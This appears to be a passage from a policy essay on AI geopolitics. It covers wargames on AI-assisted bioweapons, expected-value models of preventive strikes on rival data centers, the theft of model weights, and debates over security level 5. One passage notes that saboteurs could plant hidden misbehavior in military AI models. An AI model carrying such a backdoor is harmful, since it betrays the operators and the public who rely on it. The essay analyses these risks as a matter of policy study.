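RAND's Viral Uplift exercise gives some idea of how American officials might respond to misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped to create, and it causes a global pandemic. Meanwhile, several governments and other groups are racing to get similar weapons.

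The participants disagreed about whether AI merely helps people who could already make biological weapons or changes the threat completely, and about whether to restrict the models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Their advice depended on these views, as well as on what they thought would justify escalation and how much science and commerce they thought the country should give up for security. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

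According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a third-party summary, the exercise showed that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible. Participants consistently prioritized resilience, including vaccines and other medical countermeasures. This account fits the participants' interest in early warning, which matters most if prevention might fail.

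Officials who don't believe in containment have little reason to bomb a data center to achieve it. However, the scenario begins after the virus has escaped and others are already seeking the weapon, so it is better evidence of what officials would do once a capability had begun to spread than of whether they would use force beforehand.

Prevention looked more feasible in an earlier exercise. In Munich in February 2025, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented senior leaders with a fictional scenario in which an extremist group used AI to help cause a pandemic. NTI concluded that existing security arrangements couldn't handle such threats, but that governments had several opportunities to intervene before anyone built a weapon.

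### Striking before copies spread

Once copies exist in several countries, destroying the original does little to prevent a disaster. This is a strong reason not to strike late, but it gives a frightened state a reason to strike early. In the example at the start, a strike had a 50% chance of preventing the disaster, which made it worth 25 for that reason alone. If copies elsewhere reduced the chance to 10%, the strike would be worth only 5, less than the 20 the state would lose by striking.

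Suppose spies from any country take six months on average to copy the model, with the same chance of success every day. The chance that a copy exists is 15% after one month, 39% after three and 63% after six. A state that can't tell whether the theft has happened should value a strike after t months at

5 + 20 × e^(−t/6)

This falls below 20 after about seven and a half weeks. The state would therefore have to attack within two months of the model's completion, or preferably before. Expected theft would give a state that feared the spread of the AI a reason to hurry, whereas a laggard that feared only domination could wait for its spies to steal the model.

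Stronger protection for model weights can alarm a laggard that fears domination, but it gives a state that fears proliferation more time for inspection or talks. If the average theft lag doubled to 12 months, that state would have about 15 weeks instead of seven and a half.

States face the most pressure to strike early when they fear misuse, because a terrorist group needs few chips to misuse a model and could hide them almost anywhere. When states fear loss of control, a later strike might still help. Training a much stronger successor or running millions of copies requires large data centers, which remain visible after the weights have spread. A state that fears either of these could wait for better evidence before attacking the chips.

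An early strike has to rely on forecasts, because nobody knows before training ends whether the model will be dangerous. Such judgments can be wrong, as when the United States went to war in Iraq over weapons that didn't exist. A strike meant to prevent the model's spread could also cause it, if the developer responded by sending copies to more sites. Or the developer's government might finish the project in secret with fewer safety tests. If the attacker's own companies were building a similar model, the attacker would have to stop them too, or the strike would only delay the danger.

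Governments have less violent ways than strikes to limit the harm after a model spreads. Sytsma's RAND study *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) finds that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of dangerous AI but may not contain it permanently. Controls can weaken even when policy stays the same. Sytsma argues that the long-run task is less to control the models than to control what people need to do harm with them. For a biological weapon, that could mean checking orders for synthetic DNA, so that a terrorist with a stolen model still couldn't make the virus. Barnett and Scher consider such monitoring useful but doubt that defenses will work against every threat, because some weapons are much easier to make than to stop.

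*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining agreement with the threat of force. Under its Plan A, countries delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". This would direct the threat at chips, which are harder to copy than files. Public research would also make it harder for any country to gain a secret lead. But if the agreement collapsed, dozens of companies would already be close to building superintelligence, and an attack that missed some of their data centers might not stop them.

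## Worked cases and what they imply for guarding models

The strike inequality can be combined with the estimates of theft, absorption and conversion in one calculation. As before, a strike has a 50% chance of preventing domination (s), and the laggard would lose 100 from domination (V) and 20 from striking (C). The laggard therefore gains by striking whenever the probability of domination (P) is above 0.4. To isolate the effect of theft, suppose that the laggard's own research would certainly take too long, so G is longer than D. P is 0.22 in the base case here, compared with about 0.15 in the earlier example, because that example gave the laggard's research a 30% chance of being fast enough.

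If the theft lag is exponential, as before, with an average of m months, the chance that the copy comes too late is

P = e^(−(D − A)/m)

If A is at least as long as D, P is 1.

### Five cases

All times are in months. The expected gain is the average loss that a strike would avoid, before subtracting its cost of 20.

| Case | Average theft lag | Absorption time | Conversion time | P | Expected gain from a strike | Does a strike pay? |
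|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6 | 3 | 12 | 0.22 | 11 | No |
| Slow progress | 6 | 3 | 36 | 0.004 | 0.2 | No |
| Fast progress | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.61 | 30 | Yes |
| Strong security | 24 | 3 | 12 | 0.69 | 34 | Yes |
| Thief short of compute | 6 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 50 | Yes |

Expected theft deters the laggard from striking in the base case, but only narrowly. With the other figures unchanged, the laggard would gain by striking if the average theft lag rose from six months to about 10, if absorption rose from three months to six and a half, or if the conversion time fell from 12 months to eight and a half. Nobody can estimate any of these to within three or four months, so a government that thought it was in the base case could easily be wrong.

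The slow-progress case is much safer. Domination would have to be almost 100 times worse for the laggard before a strike was worthwhile. Even 0.004 is probably too high, because a laggard now four to nine months behind would have a good chance of matching the leader within 36 months through its own work.

A stolen model gives a thief no protection if the thief needs a year to put it to full use and the leader also needs only a year. If the thief only needed the model for hacking, putting it to use might take a month, and P would fall from 1 to about 0.16.

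Doubling V from 100 to 200 is enough to make a strike worthwhile in the base case. The expected gain becomes 0.5 × 0.22 × 200, or about 22, which exceeds the cost of 20, even though the spies are as good as before. Halving the cost of the strike would have the same effect. A government that thought domination would end its rule could easily put V at 200 where a calmer one would put it at 100, and outsiders would struggle to tell which figure it was using.

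### What the numbers leave out

The table covers only the laggard's decision. Strong security also gives the leader less reason to act before its lead is stolen, and the table can't show which effect is larger.

It also leaves out motives other than fear of domination. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a disaster ten times as bad as domination added 25 to the expected gain from a strike. With that addition, striking has a higher expected value than not striking in all five cases, including the one with slow progress.

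Finally, the laggard acts on its estimate of P. In the base case, its spies need six months on average. If its leaders think the average is 12 months, they put P at 0.47 and attack, although they would have done better to wait.

Uncertainty about the pace of AI can matter as much as uncertainty about spies. A lagging country that doesn't know whether it faces the fast-progress or the slow-progress case would gain by striking if it put the chance of fast progress above about two-thirds. New evidence about AI research could therefore provoke an attack even if neither country's security had changed.

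### When stronger security changes the decision

The strong-security case supports the claim that guarding models well could be dangerous. But the danger depends on how long the leader needs to turn its lead into dominance. These are the expected gains from a strike with an absorption time of three months:

| Conversion time | Average theft lag of 6 months | Average theft lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
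| 6 months | 30 | 44 |
| 12 months | 11 | 34 |
| 24 months | 2 | 21 |
| 36 months | 0.2 | 13 |

Better security changes whether a strike is worthwhile if the leader needs 12 months to achieve dominance and, barely, if it needs 24. A strike is worthwhile at either level of security if the leader needs only six months, and at neither if it needs 36.

These figures keep the strike's chance of success at 50%, although measures that keep thieves out of a network also keep out saboteurs. In the strong-security case, a strike is no longer worthwhile if its chance of success falls below about 29%. Good security could easily lower a cyberattack's chance of success that far, but not a missile strike's.

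If a thief has too little compute, security makes no difference to P, which is 1 whether its spies need six months or 24 to steal the model. A leader that has already cut its rival off from chips therefore adds little to the danger by protecting its weights, unless the rival could have used a stolen copy for hacking.

Leaked ideas could also offset strong protection for weights. According to a RAND study of algorithmic insights, the compute that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a laggard with a ninth of the leader's training compute could match the leader's current model after about 25 months of improvements, and leaked insights could shorten that time.

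If such leaks gave the laggard's own research a 50% chance of being fast enough, P in the strong-security case would fall from 0.69 to 0.34, and a strike would no longer be worthwhile. A leader that protected its weights but leaked ideas might therefore frighten its rival much less than one that kept everything secret.

### Delaney's advice on security level 5

Delaney connects this dispute to security level 5, which would keep out even the most capable states. People who prefer a standoff based on mutual sabotage to an American race for superintelligence, Delaney writes, might choose not to pursue that level. Rivals could then see more of each other's projects and carry out more effective cyberattacks, so they would be less likely to resort to missiles.

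Delaney advises those who prefer the American race to do nearly the opposite: harden data centers in advance, invest in training that runs across many sites, and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Delaney doesn't choose between these preferences, but says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without a slowdown, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

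Delaney stops short of level 5 because weak security makes mild attacks effective, so the laggard has no need for violent ones. Theft isn't among Delaney's reasons. Supporters of the argument from theft want weak security because it keeps the laggard close enough that it has no need to attack at all. Weak security could have both effects, but it would probably also lead to regular sabotage. In the base case, P is still well above the 0.1 at which the earlier covert cyberattack became worthwhile.

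Hendrycks and Khoja, in AI Frontiers, advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Here they come very close to claiming that the hope of theft prevents war. The warning fits China better than Russia, which has too little compute to use a stolen model widely.

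An unnamed reader who defended MAIM in a reply to Wildeford and Delaney called the theft of weights arguably a type of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between states. The reader wanted states to preserve their mutual vulnerability even if projects became harder to spy on or steal from, and suggested that they could agree not to harden their AI infrastructure in various ways, or threaten to attack anyone who tried to build a large underground data center. Wildeford and Delaney mention making AI intentionally vulnerable as one possible way to uphold MAIM, but don't recommend it. They also describe the alternative of hardening AI projects, hiding their progress and promising massive retaliation, but call it risky.

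None of these writers recommends weakening laboratories' existing protection. They oppose the highest level of security (level 5), or hardening that would alarm rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues still want developers to guard weights against terrorists. The "security doomers" whom Brundage describes may also end up opposing level 5, but because of feasibility and cost.

### Whether weak security discourages racing

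A more sweeping objection to security concerns the race to build AI rather than preventive strikes. In *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, Jordan infers from two extreme cases that each step toward better security makes racing more attractive. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one or gain a military advantage from it, so only a philanthropist would pay for artificial general intelligence. If theft were impossible, the winner could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a huge incentive to race.

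*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better security could encourage racing because it makes winning more valuable for the state that has it and losing worse for its rivals. Suppose a state would gain 100 by winning and lose 100 by losing, and an extra effort would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points but use resources worth 15. The higher chance is worth 20, so the state makes the effort. If expected theft halved both the gain and the loss, the higher chance would be worth only 10, and the state wouldn't make the effort. The post doesn't claim that this effect is likely or that better security is harmful on balance.

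Jordan objects that if theft removed the reward for building AI, investors would have had little reason to put $40 billion into OpenAI in a single funding round while states could probably steal its models. One likely explanation is that a spy agency can't openly sell a stolen model to OpenAI's customers. State theft may therefore end a country's military lead while costing the company that built the model very little revenue. If so, weak security does little to slow the companies that do most of the racing.

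Jordan also leaves misuse aside, and accepts that for anyone mainly worried about it, the case for better security is much stronger.

### The case against leaving models exposed

A company can't leave a model open to one thief without leaving it open to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations. A developer that misuses its own model risks its reputation, its customers and legal penalties, but a thief has much less to lose.

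Suppose ten governments and hacking groups other than the intended thief each have a 3% chance per year of stealing a model if its security is weak, and a 0.5% chance if it is strong. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is then 26% with weak security and 5% with strong. If strong security also raised the yearly chance of a strike by two percentage points, weak security would be better only if a strike were more than about 11 times as harmful as one of these thefts. The figures are invented, but they show why the disagreement is hard to settle. A strike that led to nuclear war could be far more than 11 times as harmful as most thefts, while a strike on one empty building could be less harmful than a theft that helped terrorists make a virus.

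Saboteurs can use the same security gaps as spies. Arnold cites Gladstone AI's finding that some attacks could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. Covino and Delaney worry that a saboteur could plant hidden misbehavior in AI meant for the US armed forces or power grid. A leader that left its network open to thieves would have to wonder whether it could trust its own models.

Covino and Delaney also warn that Chinese hackers could come to know more about American companies' internal models than American national security officials do. China would then know how large the American lead was, but the US government might not, and it could make threats or promises based on a mistaken view of its own strength.

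Weak security could also leave the leader less time for safety work. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, argues that the United States needs a healthy lead as a buffer for that work.

Jordan might answer that a developer expecting theft wouldn't have entered the race, and so wouldn't need a buffer. That could be true of a government that wanted only dominance. But once a rival has stolen a model that a company built for commercial reasons, the theft can only add to the pressure to hurry.

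Mazarr rejects the idea that vulnerability is stabilizing. In his view, the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War because neither could launch a successful first strike, and MAIM reverses this logic by making strikes easy. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States disperses, hides and hardens its own so that nobody could profit from an attack. His proposal would lower s in the inequality so far that P hardly matters.

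The Cold War comparison only partly supports Mazarr. A hidden submarine lets its owner retaliate, but a hardened data center also lets its owner keep improving its AI, which is what the laggard fears. Hiding data centers would also make false beliefs more likely and conflict with the transparency Mazarr wants the United States to offer. His approach works best if progress is as gradual as he expects.

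Most practical proposals call for better protection. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to develop a standard for level 5 and says that "a safe future routes through strong security and containment". *Security*, a talk from May 2025, sets the more limited goal of giving American laboratories the option of level 5 within three years. That option would let the leader wait until a model was dangerous enough to justify the expense. It would also leave rivals unsure when the leader might block theft, and that uncertainty could prompt an attack.

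The leader could threaten to punish thieves as well as defend against them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what would do most to protect AI. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging it topped the list of most important measures. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security, as the paper discloses, but a deterrence strategy, which could include sanctions and diplomatic penalties, is mainly a task for governments. The paper also warns of a security dilemma, because publicly declaring AI a strategic asset could advertise its value and its weakness.

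Penalties would affect a laggard's choice between theft and attack. If the United States threatened the same response to copying a model as to wrecking a data center, a laggard willing to risk that response would have less reason to choose theft. Gekker and colleagues suggest that researchers work out proportionate responses to different hostile acts, including theft and sabotage. A much lighter penalty for theft than for sabotage would preserve some of the incentive to steal rather than attack, even while the leader tried to make theft difficult.
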